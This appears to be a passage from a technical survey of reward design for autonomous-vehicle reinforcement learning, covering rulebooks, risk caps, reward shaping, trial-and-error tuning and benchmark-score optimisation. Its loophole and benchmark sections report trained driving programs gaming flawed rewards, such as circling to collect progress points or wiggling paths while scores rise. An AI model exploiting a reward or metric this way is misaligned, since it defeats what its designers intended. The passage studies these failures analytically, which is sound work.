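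A company's cost from a crash differs from the total harm. Suppose the company bears $30,000 of the $150,000 loss, through repairs and claims, and earns $3 of the $6 net gain from each trip. It then breaks even at one crash per 100,000 km, while everyone together breaks even at one per 250,000 km. A car that crashes every 150,000 km would make money for the company but leave everyone together worse off. Knox and colleagues' proposal avoids this by counting the victims as stakeholders. If the company pays a family $2 million after a death, the family's gain offsets the company's loss, and the $14.2 million loss from the death remains. But the company writes the software, and it has a financial reason to count only its own, smaller cost.

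## Ranking attributes and setting limits: rulebooks, priorities and constraints

Pricing every outcome in dollars forces a designer to say how many minutes an injury or a broken traffic law is worth. A designer who can't defend such a figure might rank the attributes instead, so that the car protects people first, obeys the law second and saves time only after that. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues formalized this idea at nuTonomy, a self-driving company, and report using it on the company's cars (*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, 2019).

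### Rules in order of priority

In the rulebook framework, a *rule* is a function that measures how badly a complete drive violates some requirement, with zero for full compliance. The requirement can come from the law, or it can be a short route or a comfortable ride. A *rulebook* is a finite set of rules with an order of priority, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked. One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it violates more, there is a higher-priority rule that it violates less.

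Suppose an obstacle is in the car's lane. The table, adapted from an example by Censi and colleagues, uses 1 for a violation and 0 for compliance.

| Drive | Route blocked | Leaves the lane | Too close to the obstacle | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | longer |
| Cross the line and pass wide | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

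The rule against a blocked route has the highest priority and path length the lowest, while lane keeping and clearance are unranked against each other. Squeezing past and passing wide are both better than stopping, because both avoid breaking the highest-priority rule, but neither is better than the other. Squeezing past is best if the designer ranks lane keeping above clearance, and passing wide is best if clearance ranks higher.

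Censi and colleagues see the incomplete order as an advantage. They would like national regulation, based on public debate, to set the main priorities, and manufacturers to settle the rest. But a utility function gives every drive a number, so any two drives can be compared. Somebody therefore has to complete the order before a rulebook can serve as a utility function.

A rulebook forbids no drive outright. When an ambulance comes up behind a car at a red light, a hard limit rejects every option, whereas a rulebook selects the one that breaks the less important rule. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) applies this principle in a controller that first looks for a manoeuvre that satisfies all the rules and, if there is none, relaxes them step by step according to their priority. The paper also uses the controller to grade finished drives.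 A drive fails if the controller can find another that violates the rules less, so unavoidable violations alone don't make a drive fail.

The order can still be wrong. One of Censi and colleagues' rulebooks puts avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ahead of avoiding those that others cause. It would therefore rank the earlier policy that brakes at every shadow above the smoother one, even though the braking policy leads to ten collisions instead of three.

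A single ranking of rules may not suit every situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, sorts rules into five groups, from safety-critical rules to passenger comfort, and reorders the groups for different contexts, such as when emergency vehicles are present. The car must then recognise which context it is in.

### Why strict priority keeps the car parked

A rulebook in which every rule has its own rank amounts to *strict priority*, also called lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way. Options are compared on the most important rule first, and the next rule matters only if they tie. This removes the need for weights or a common scale, so nobody has to say how many km/h-seconds of speeding equal one illegal pass of a school bus.

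Strict priorities cause difficulty once outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a 10 km trip carries a 1 in 66,800 chance of a crash, the rate for American drivers in their sixties, and a parked car carries none. If avoiding crashes has strict priority, the car must stay parked, however valuable the trip is. Making the car a thousand times safer would not change this, because its risk would still be above zero. Similarly, if one route has a crash risk of 1.000 in a million and another 0.999 in a million, the car must take the second even if it is an hour longer. Estimated risks are hardly ever exactly equal, so the lower-priority rules almost never affect the choice.

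Under strict priority, driving ranks below staying parked at every chance of success short of certainty, and above it at certainty. There is therefore no indifference point, meaning a chance of success at which the two rank equally, and this violates the continuity axiom. No utility function can reproduce this ranking, because finite scores for the three outcomes always produce an indifference point at finite odds.

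### Steep weights

A designer can get close to strict priority with weights that rise steeply enough. Suppose the three rules are not to hit anyone, not to cross a solid line and not to brake hard, and breaking them adds a penalty of 4, 2 and 1 points respectively. Each weight exceeds the sum of those below it, so breaking the top rule alone (4) is worse than breaking both of the others (3). If it is certain which rules each drive will break, ranking drives by total penalty gives the same order as strict priority.

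Under uncertainty, penalties of 4 for hitting someone and 1 for hard braking no longer reproduce strict priority. A manoeuvre with a 20% chance of hitting someone has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, while one that is sure to involve hard braking has a penalty of 1. The function therefore selects the 20% chance of hitting someone, which strict priority would forbid. It makes the same choice whenever the chance is below 25%.

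*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) uses weights of this kind in a "rank-preserving reward". Each rule's weight grows exponentially with its priority, so satisfying a rule adds more reward than satisfying all the lower-priority rules together. The planner can then maximise one smooth function instead of working through every combination of rules.

The ratio between successive weights determines how much risk the function tolerates. If each weight is twice the next, the top of three rules has 4 times the weight of the bottom one. If each is a thousand times the next, the top rule has a million times the weight, and the function justifies hard braking to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone. A designer who chooses the ratio only to keep the rules in order sets this trade-off without considering it. Adding a rule in the middle, such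 as one about indicators, also changes the trade-off, doubling the top-to-bottom ratio in the first case and multiplying it by a thousand in the second.

The ranking can also fail when an algorithm adds up the scores over time. With weights of 4, 2 and 1 applied at every step, five steps of hard braking receive a larger total penalty than one step in which the car hits someone.

### Differences too small to count

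Another repair is to ignore small differences in the higher-priority attribute so that lower-priority ones can affect the choice. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) trains a simulated car this way. For each objective, a separate program learns the value of every available action, which is the total reward to expect after taking it. The car first keeps the actions whose safety value is within a set margin of the best one. From these it keeps those good enough for the next objective, and so on down the list.

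The margin applies to each decision, so small losses can add up. Li and Czarnecki show that the total loss on an objective stays below the margin divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. If a collision scores −1, the margin is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the bound is 0.01 / 0.01 = 1, a full collision, so it guarantees nothing. Keeping the loss below 0.0001 would require a margin of 0.000001, which is probably finer than a trained network can estimate. Li and Czarnecki describe the learned values as very inaccurate, and they chose a margin relative to the best action because a fixed cut-off would be unreliable.

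*Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a proportional margin, so its speed program chooses only among actions whose safety value is at least a set fraction of the best. The result therefore depends on where zero is on the safety scale. For example, a fraction of 0.9 excludes an action with a value of 8 when the best value is 10. Adding 90 to every value changes no preference, but the rule now keeps that action because 98 is more than 0.9 times 100.

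Ignoring small differences can also make preferences circular. Suppose a car can pass a cyclist in three ways, each faster than the one before, with injury risks of 1, 1.8 and 2.6 in a million, and it ignores risk differences below 1 in a million. It ranks the second above the first and the third above the second because they are faster. But the first and third differ by 1.6 in a million, so it ranks the first above the third because it is safer. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the first option's utility would have to be higher than itself.

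A fixed threshold avoids the circle. In Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, each rule gets an acceptable level of risk, and the rule counts only the excess:

excess = max(risk − threshold, 0)

With a threshold of 2 in a million, the first two ways of passing the cyclist both stay within it, so the faster one wins, and the third loses to both. By choosing the threshold, the designer also directly sets the crash rate at which the order of driving and staying parked switches. But the preference still jumps at that rate without passing through indifference, so the rule has no expected-utility form. Below the threshold, extra safety has no value, so a manoeuvre with a risk of 1.9 in a million beats one with a risk of 0.1 in a million if it saves a second. Just above the threshold, strict priority returns, and no saving of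 time can justify any extra risk.

Wongpiromsarn's example shows how much the result depends on the threshold. A car at 15 m/s approaches pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. A few might step out whatever the car does, and more will if it slows down, because they think it is giving way. The rule against collisions has top priority, and its violations are measured by the square of the impact speed. Lane keeping comes next, followed by traffic flow and comfort, which are not ranked against each other.

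| Manoeuvre | Chance of a collision | Squared speed at impact | Average violation | Lower rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | none |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | traffic flow, slightly |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | none | 0 | traffic flow, comfort |
| Keep speed, move over 1 metre | 0 | none | 0 | lane keeping |

If the designer accepts a collision chance of up to 1 in 1,000, keeping going is best because it breaks no other rule. If not, moving over is best if the lane rule tolerates one metre, and stopping is best if it doesn't. Slowing gently has the highest chance of a collision, but it is best if the designer considers only the worst case, accepts a squared impact speed of 175 but not 225, and doesn't tolerate leaving the lane. The probabilities are illustrative, but a car that accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance once a day would hit someone about every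 three years.

A risk threshold also needs a unit, such as risk per manoeuvre or per kilometre. If a car may take a one-in-a-million risk of crashing on each manoeuvre and a 10 km trip contains 500 manoeuvres, the risk per trip can reach 1 in 2,000. That is one crash per 20,000 km, a far higher rate than that of sober 16- and 17-year-old drivers.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) adds an algorithm that searches for the best policy under such a rulebook and, whenever it stops, bounds how far its answer could be from the best. One test was a simulated motorway merge with rules on collisions, braking forced on the car behind, following distance and comfort. The algorithm takes the thresholds as given, and its bound holds only if the designer knows how fast each risk can change when the policy changes slightly.

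### Caps on risk

Instead of ranking everything, a designer can cap a few risks and let the car optimise the rest. In symbols, the learning program maximises the expected reward J_R while keeping the expected violation J_C at or below a cap d. The usual method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, turns this into a weighted score:

J_R − λ (J_C − d)

The designer chooses the cap, and training adjusts the weight λ, raising it while violations exceed the cap and lowering it once they are below it. Safety is therefore still traded against other outcomes, but at a rate that depends on how hard the cap is to meet. If the cap is easy to meet, λ falls to zero and further safety adds nothing to the objective. If it is nearly impossible to meet, λ can grow until violations outweigh almost everything else in the objective.

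Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, applied caps to a driving program built on a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The underlying training method samples a group of plans for the same scene and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The main reward was the weighted part of the extended PDM score (EPDMS), which includes progress and comfort. They turned three of the score's gates into constraints, each to be met by at least 99% of plans: avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area and not driving against traffic.

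The table gives results on difficult scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark. The first score is for recorded scenes and the second for synthetic ones that test how well the program recovers from errors. The other columns refer to the recorded scenes.

| Training | EPDMS, recorded | EPDMS, synthetic | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human drivers only | 0.651 | 0.444 | 95.3% | 78.9% | 83.6% |
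| EPDMS itself as the reward | 0.612 | 0.381 | 89.7% | 80.0% | 94.4% |
| Caps, new method | 0.774 | 0.516 | 95.7% | 92.8% | 79.6% |
| Caps, older method | 0.737 | 0.536 | 98.6% | 89.1% | 72.1% |

A reasonable measure for judging driving can be a poor training objective. For example, training directly on EPDMS lowered EPDMS scores. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the gates, which give every failing plan a zero and so provide little information about which ones were closer to passing.

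The two methods with caps are harder to rank. The older one, which trains an extra network to estimate future reward, had about a third as many at-fault collisions on the recorded scenes but left the drivable area more often. Which method is better depends on how bad an at-fault collision is relative to leaving the drivable area, and EPDMS gives a score of zero for either.

Girgis and colleagues also found that training works better when each component is rescaled to a common spread within the group before the components are added together. If the program adds them first, raising the weight on one constraint also changes the effective weights on all the others, so training may not apply the weights the designer chose. Rescaling first raised EPDMS from 0.743 to 0.774 on recorded scenes and from 0.436 to 0.516 on synthetic ones.

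None of the three 99% targets held in the test. Compliance with the driving direction came closest, at 98.9% on recorded scenes. On synthetic scenes, only 89.7% of plans complied with the driving direction and 85.3% avoided at-fault collisions. A cap enforced on training scenes doesn't guarantee the same rate on harder ones. The cap also applies to the average across scenes, so a program can meet it with a hundred violations in ten thousand scenes even if all hundred happen at school crossings.

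Users of the method choose the cap, and Girgis and colleagues set it at 99%, which allows one collision in a hundred four-second plans. This may be a sensible training target for difficult scenes, but on the road it would mean a crash every 400 seconds on average. The British requirement of an "acceptably low risk" of infractions is a cap of the same form.

### A hierarchical reward from 2025

*Balancing Progress and Safety* arranges the driving objectives in priority levels, as in a rulebook, and then adds them up with weights that shrink by a factor of four from one level to the next.

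| Level | What it scores | Points |
|---|---|---|
| End of the drive | arriving | +50, or +25 if far from the lane's centre |
| End of the drive | collision | −25 to −50, rising with speed |
| End of the drive | leaving the road | −50 |
| Traffic rules | any violation | −1 per step |
| Progress | distance covered, as a share of the maximum | up to +1 per step |
| Risk | closeness to the most dangerous road user or obstacle | up to −1 per step |
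| Driving style | deviation from 4 m/s and from the lane's centre | weight 0.25 |
| Comfort | acceleration, jerk and steering rate | weight 0.0625 |

Rulebooks often rank progress last. Here it ranks equal to risk and above style and comfort, because a learning program that gets almost no reward for moving may learn never to move.

The risk term surrounds each nearby vehicle with a *risk field*, an elliptical zone in which the penalty rises as the car gets closer. Along the direction of travel, for a car following another, the penalty is

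1 / (1 + (gap / r)⁴)⁴

where r is the desired gap. It equals 1 at contact, about 0.78 at half the desired gap and 0.06 at the full gap, and almost vanishes beyond that. Half of the risk score uses fixed clearances of 2 metres lengthwise and half a metre sideways. The other half calculates r from stopping distances in the manner of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which gives about 4.7 metres when both cars travel at 4 m/s. For vehicles on crossing paths, a penalty based on time to collision replaces this second half.

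The test was run in the CARLA simulator at junctions without traffic lights. The program trained at seven junctions and drove through three others, in three densities of traffic. The comparison used two reduced versions of the reward. One included only traffic rules and progress, and the other added style and comfort but had no risk term.

| Average over the three densities | Rules and progress | With style and comfort | Complete, with risk |
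|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 27.3% | 48.6% | 60.7% |
| Collided | 53.3% | 50.7% | 29.6% |
| Left the road | 19.2% | 0.1% | 9.7% |

The paper reports that collisions fell by 21% on average, but its figures show a fall of 21 percentage points compared with the version that lacked only the risk term, or about two fifths in relative terms. The complete version also left the road in nearly one drive in ten, against one in a thousand without the risk term. Counting both kinds of failure, the improvement is about 11.5 points. The reward penalizes leaving the road at least as heavily as the fastest collision, so by that standard roughly half the gain disappears. The risk term clearly changes how the program drives, but the program still collides on 30% of its drives, which is far too often for use on real roads.

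The published weights also allow the test with the three drives. Take a trip of 200 steps at the desired 4 m/s, which is two thirds of the maximum speed, so each step earns 0.67 for progress. A stationary car loses 0.125 per step for not travelling at the desired speed. Without discounting, the scores are:

- crash halfway: 66.7 − 41.7 = 25
- parked: −25
- arrival: 133.3 + 50 ≈ 183

The crash scores above staying parked, so the reward fails the preference-order check. Even ten steps of the maximum risk penalty just before impact would lower the crash's score only to 15. The cause is the same as in the CIRL reward, even though this reward ranks collisions at the top of its hierarchy.

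A long wait can still lower the reward more than a collision, as in the earlier example of the delivery van. The reward has no penalty for running out of time, but a stationary car loses 0.125 points per step. After 200 steps (20 seconds, if each step lasts a tenth of a second), it has lost 25 points, as much as it would lose by rolling into the obstacle at almost no speed.

The reward also penalizes both risk and collisions, which counts the same danger twice, and it scores the distance from the lane's centre both during the drive and on arrival. It omits fuel, wear and yielding to pedestrians at crossings. It may still be a better training signal than its reduced versions, which is the only comparison the experiment tested.

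### Choosing the weights afterwards

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward at each step and the value of a policy are both lists of numbers, with one number per objective. Li and Czarnecki point out that every algorithm of this kind implicitly defines an order on those lists, and they chose strict priority with margins. Because the objectives stay separate, engineers can reuse the part that learned to avoid collisions when the traffic rules change, or replace a learned part with hand-written rules.

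A different approach is to train many policies, discard those that another policy beats on every objective, and let someone choose from the rest. Suppose three remain for a 10 km commute:

| Policy | Crashes per million km | Minutes per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 10 |
| Brisk | 6 | 9.5 |

This is easier than choosing weights in advance, because the designer can see what each choice leads to. But the choice still implies a weight. At the earlier figure of $150,000 per crash, moving from the cautious to the medium policy adds $1.50 of expected crash loss per trip and saves two minutes, so it makes sense only if an hour is worth at least $45. Moving from the medium to the brisk policy adds another $6 and saves half a minute, so it makes sense only if an hour is worth at least $720. A designer who picks the medium policy therefore implicitly values an hour at between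 $45 and $720.

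## Rewarding outcomes or rewarding habits: shaping, loopholes and tuning

Crashes and travel time are outcomes, so a designer can ask what each is worth. Many published rewards also include terms that can't sensibly be valued this way, such as the distance from the middle of the lane. Drivers keep to the middle because it usually keeps them clear of other traffic, not for its own sake.

The standard textbooks by Russell and Norvig on artificial intelligence and by Sutton and Barto on reinforcement learning advise designers to reward the outcomes they want rather than the behavior they think will produce them. Knox and colleagues summarize this advice as specifying "how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Sutton and Barto add that knowledge about good driving belongs in the program's initial policy or in its initial estimates of each situation's value.

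One of the rewards in the survey penalises changing lanes. Suppose the penalty equals a minute of delay, or 33 cents at $20 an hour, and the driver alongside is weaving. Moving one lane away would lower the chance of a crash by one in a million. At the earlier figure of $150,000 per crash, that is worth 15 cents, less than the penalty, so the car stays beside the weaving driver. A function that measures harm, comfort and delay already counts the effects of lane changes that startle passengers or force others to brake, without penalising the lane changes that don't.

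### Habits in published rewards

Knox and colleagues are confident that 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed used reward shaping, and consider another two arguable. The shaping encouraged habits such as steering straight, overtaking, keeping away from other vehicles and staying out of the opposite lane. They examined ten papers closely, including eight of the 13. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping could change which policy was best. Only two acknowledged using shaping.

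Mixing the two makes failures hard to diagnose. Most of the eight papers evaluated their trained programs by other measures, such as collision rate, and only three reported the total reward. Without that total, readers can't tell whether a program that crashes often failed to maximise its reward or maximised a bad one.

In a recent example, *Mining the Long Tail*, Guillen-Perez (2025) trained planners on recorded Waymo drives. The reward was a weighted sum whose main terms were progress, distance from other road users, comfort, closeness to the intended path and compliance at red lights. The red-light term penalises a car for moving near the stop line, even though it has to do so to stop there. Better selection of training examples cut collisions from 16.0% to 5.5% of test scenarios. All the planners used the same reward, so the reward doesn't explain the difference between them, but it may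 explain some of the remaining collisions.

True attributes can also conflict with each other. Rewarding fuel savings discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues reply that with correct weights the fuel saved would hardly ever outweigh a collision, and that any trade the optimiser did make would raise overall utility. By contrast, more of a rewarded habit can lower overall utility. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Distance from the lane's centre may predict good driving well among ordinary drivers but much less well among programs trained to minimise it.

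### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers still need some way to help a program that learns little from one score at the end of a long drive. Ng, Harada and Russell found a safe one in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is a guess at how promising that situation is. Moving from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

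F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a drive of three steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + γ²[γΦ(s₄) − Φ(s₃)] = γ³Φ(s₄) − Φ(s₁)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, which makes this a telescoping sum. If the designer sets the potential of every final situation to zero, only −Φ(s₁) remains, and that depends only on where the drive starts. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so their order and the indifference point stay the same.

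In the commute example, let the potential be −2 for each kilometre still to go, so it is −20 at home and 0 at the office. Without discounting, each kilometre towards the office earns 2 points and each kilometre away from it loses 2. A car that crashes halfway has earned 10 points, and it earns another 10 as the drive ends and its potential goes from −10 to 0. The parked car also gets a total of 20 when its drive ends, so these points give the crashed car no advantage over it.

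| Drive | True utility | Shaping, final potential set to 0 | Shaping, final potential left as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash halfway | −1,005 | +20 | +10 |
| Parked | 0 | +20 | 0 |
| Arrival | 20 | +20 | +20 |

The last column shows the scores when the designer forgets to reset the potential. The three drives score −995, 0 and 40, and the tolerated crash rate doubles from one per 508 km to one per 254 km.

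Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment. A designer may know that the reward won't do so on the roads in question, but then has to argue why. An extra reward passes Knox and colleagues' check if it uses a known safe method or is backed by a persuasive argument.

Safe shaping does not correct faults in the true reward. It also guarantees nothing about a program that stops learning before it finds the best policy, because shaping is meant to change what the program learns first.

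### Which driving terms can take this form

Progress best fits the form of a potential. The 2017 CARLA reward, which gives 1 point per metre, almost has this form, except that a car keeps its points after a crash. Its bonus for speed gained has the same defect. If both terms became proper potentials, they would add the same constant to every drive, and the remaining scores would be −2 for crashing, 0 for staying parked and 0 for arriving. Crashing would then rank last, as it should, but arriving would score no better than staying parked, because the reward has no term for reaching the destination.

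| Term | Usual form | Possible potential | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane centring | penalty for each step off centre | minus the distance from the centre | returning to the centre repays the cost of leaving it |
| Following distance | penalty for each step too close | minus the shortfall in the gap | dropping back repays the cost of closing up |
| Target speed | reward for each step at the target | minus the difference from the target | reaching the target pays, but holding it earns nothing more |
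| Overtaking | bonus for each car passed | number of those cars now behind | a car that falls behind again loses the bonus |
| Lane changes | penalty for each change | none that penalises every change | moving out and back costs nothing overall |

Suppose a car drives half a metre off centre for ten seconds to give a cyclist room. Under a penalty of 1 point per metre, applied every tenth of a second, the car loses 50 points. With the potential, and no discounting, it loses half a point when it moves out and regains it when it moves back.

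The terms still serve as hints but no longer affect the final ranking. A designer who wants a term to affect the ranking probably cares about it as an outcome. Tailgating, for instance, frightens passengers and breaks the law, so a complete function should penalise it under passenger comfort and legality for as long as it lasts. The risk field in the 2025 hierarchical reward penalises the car for as long as it is close to others. If the field were used as a potential instead, it would reward the car for backing away without penalising it a second time for danger that the collision penalty already covers.

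### Loopholes

A *loophole* is undesired behaviour that the function scores above the desired behaviour. In the classic example, a car drives in circles because the reward gives it 1 point for every metre it moves closer to its destination but subtracts nothing when it moves away. On a circle 20 metres across, the car gains about 20 points per lap. At 5 metres per second, each lap takes 12.6 seconds, so in ten and a half minutes the car gains 1,000 points, as many as for completing a one-kilometre trip, and it can continue indefinitely. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported that a simulated bicycle had learned to circle in much the same way, because their reward function rewarded approaching the goal but did not penalise riding away. A potential closes this loophole because, over each lap, the car loses as many points moving away as it gains moving closer.

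Designers usually find loopholes by noticing bad behaviour in a trained program and asking whether the reward encourages it. Knox and colleagues suggest a stricter test. The designer calculates the utility of the bad drive, changes the drive as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, and calculates the utility again. If the bad version scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

Suppose a trained car keeps to the centre of its lane and passes a cyclist too closely. In a corrected drive, it moves over by 0.6 metres for four seconds. If the reward subtracts 0.1 points per metre off centre every tenth of a second, moving over loses 0.6 × 0.1 × 40 = 2.4 points. If moving over also lowers the chance of a collision by 1 in 100,000, and the penalty for a collision is 1,000 points, it reduces the expected collision penalty by 0.01 points. The close pass scores 2.39 points higher,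 so the car has learned the behaviour that the reward favours. If the corrected drive had scored higher, the designer should have suspected the training rather than the reward.

For this reason, Knox and colleagues think it is unfair to blame the program with terms such as "reward hacking", since it has correctly optimised a flawed function. They found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. The only loophole they report is a mild one from the car-racing game, where the cars took slower lines through bends because the reward was higher in the middle of the track.

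The absence of worse cases is weak evidence that the rewards were sound. A program that learns poorly may never find a loophole, and one that learns well may find it only after longer training. Knox and colleagues suggest another explanation: the designers had already run into the worst loopholes and adjusted the reward until they disappeared.

### Tuning until the car drives well

*Trial-and-error reward design* means adjusting the reward until the trained program drives well. All eight of the research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had used this method.

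The reward is supposed to define the task, but here the designer changes the task to suit one attempt at solving it. In the commute example, a beginner program that crashes on one trip in ten keeps the car at home unless the collision penalty is below 180. A designer who tunes the penalty until the car starts to drive will therefore set it below 180 because of the beginner's crash rate, although a threshold of one crash per million kilometres requires a penalty of about 2 million.

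A tuned reward can also *overfit*, working under the conditions in which it was tuned but failing elsewhere. Designers typically tune with short training runs and then train the final program for longer, which gives it time to find faults in the reward that the short runs missed. Tuning also biases comparisons between learning algorithms, because it favours whichever algorithm the designer used while tuning.

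In 2021, Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences of designing rewards by trial and error. Several of them then worked with Booth on *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), which tested for overfitting. In computational experiments, a reward that suited one learning algorithm, or one group of its settings, could be a poor choice for another. In a controlled study, expert practitioners designed rewards as they usually would, and these also showed overfitting. The experts tended to set the reward for each action by judging how good it was in each situation. But a learning program maximises the sum of the rewards, so rewards that look sensible at each step can together favour the wrong behaviour. For example, Toromanoff and colleagues' driving reward gives a waiting car a quarter of a point at each step, which would eventually outweigh the reward for arriving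 if no rule ended the drive.

The same weakness affects the choice of test roads. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) observes that designers check a reward against the scenarios they have in mind, while the program will meet others. It proposes that the program treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, valid mainly in the conditions the designer wrote it for, and act cautiously elsewhere. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), software chooses the next test road for the designer. In trials with a simulated designer, this worked better than choosing roads at random or choosing those that looked difficult. One of the roads that revealed a problem had only two human-driven vehicles on it, so a designer who tested only obviously hard cases would have missed the automated car's crash there.

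Knox and colleagues accept tuning in two cases. A designer may adjust shaping by trial and error if it is separate from the true reward, because shaping is part of the solution. A designer may also revise the reward function after learning something about the task from watching a program. For example, a designer who sees a car block a junction may realise that the function omitted delay to other traffic. It is legitimate to add that attribute, but not to lower its weight until the training curve improves.

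### Rewards written by language models

Researchers have also handed this tuning to AI models. *Eureka* (2023) had a language model write reward functions and revise them over repeated rounds, and later systems apply the idea to driving. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect*, built a system for the CARLA simulator in which several copies of a vision-language model, which processes both text and images, divide up the work:

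1. One copy sets the aim of the next stage of training.
2. Others analyse the results so far, write a reward function as program code and choose the traffic conditions for practice.
3. The system produces several such combinations at once and trains a driving program on each.
4. Each program then drives repeatedly in the hardest conditions it has practised in, and another copy of the model rates clips of the driving.
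5. A last copy compares the ratings with the rates of success and collision, selects the best combination, and the cycle restarts from there.

If the code needs a measurement that the simulator doesn't yet supply, a person decides whether to add it.

This is faster trial-and-error design. The system keeps whichever reward produced the best driver after a limited period of training, which is the selection rule that leads to overfitting. Peng and colleagues set out to build a shaped reward and measure its fitness separately, by the rate at which the car completes its task, so the tuning is legitimate by Knox and colleagues' standard. But the true objective is then the success rate, perhaps together with the model's assessment of the clips, and a success rate does not measure fuel use, noise or whether the car frightens a cyclist. The reward also changes from stage to stage, so there is no single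 function to apply the eight checks to.

Peng and colleagues report that their system works with several learning algorithms. Because the system writes new rewards during each training run, this suggests that the procedure transfers between algorithms. Booth and colleagues asked whether a finished reward also transfers.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites two other systems. *RF-Agent* organises the search for a reward as a tree. In *REvolve*, language models revise rewards in response to human feedback, which can include things that a success rate misses, such as whether the ride looked frightening.

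### When a benchmark score becomes the reward

Many developers now train on a benchmark's score instead of writing a reward, especially the PDM score (PDMS) of NAVSIM. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested how driving changes as the score rises. It compared published planners before and after optimisation, measuring behaviour that the score omits or barely reflects.

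Most of the planners first learned to imitate human drivers and then trained with reinforcement learning, with PDMS or a variant as the reward. GTRS-Dense learned from predicted scores instead, and TOAD leaves its planner unchanged but searches for a higher-scoring path during the drive. The table gives scores out of 100. Heading jitter, in radians, measures how much a planned path wiggles.

| Planner | PDMS | Change in EPDMS | Change in driving direction | Change in lane keeping | Heading jitter |
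|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | 86.3 → 90.5 | +1.9 | −1.1 | −5.8 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion parameters | 86.9 → 90.3 | +1.7 | −0.5 | −2.5 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | +1.9 | −0.1 | −1.2 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive, versions 1 and 2 | 88.1 → 90.9 | +0.3* | −0.9 | −2.0 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| GTRS-Dense | 89.3 → 90.3 | +0.3* | −0.1* | −0.9 | 0.48 → 0.50* |
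| TOAD | 94.8 → 94.9* | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.39 → 0.25 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | +9.7 | +1.5 | +1.4 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

\* Change not statistically reliable.

Six of the seven planners kept to their lanes less well after optimisation, but NoRD improved on nearly everything. It started from a much lower score, which left more room for real improvement, and it chooses among paths taken from human driving, which may rule out the strangest manoeuvres. Optimising for an incomplete score can therefore make unmeasured behaviour worse, but it doesn't have to.

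Zhu and colleagues traced the insensitivity to three causes, one of which is that PDMS gives no weight to driving on the correct side of the road. They constructed 42 pairs of plans that matched in everything the score measures, with one plan in each pair driving against traffic. The wrong-way plans covered an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, yet their scores differed from those of the lawful plans by about 0.002 points out of 100. They would have lost about 80 points if driving direction had been a gate.

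Thresholds are another cause. The comfort term gives full marks to any motion within its limits, and only 0.14% of the plans failed it. DiffusionDrive's second version generated 800 candidate plans for each of 450 difficult scenes. In 274 of those scenes, two or more plans tied for the highest score, even though the tied plans ranged from smooth to violently wiggly.

The remaining cause is that the simulated controller, which turns a plan into motion, smooths the plan before the benchmark scores it. Reinforcement learning raised the peak acceleration in the smaller ReCogDrive's plans from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak acceleration along the road rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². When Zhu and colleagues removed at least 70% of the wiggles in DiffusionDrive's plans, the average score changed by less than one point.

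EPDMS covers more of this behaviour, including consistency between successive plans, so a gain on both scores is better evidence of improvement. Most of the planners in the table gained on EPDMS when Zhu and colleagues rescored the same plans. In the full test on difficult scenes, however, the overall change for both versions of ReCogDrive and for Qwen-Drive was too small to distinguish from zero, because much less consistent plans offset gains in progress and road-keeping. On the original scenes, the consistency score fell from 76 to 33 out of 100 for the smaller ReCogDrive and from 77 to 20 for the larger one.

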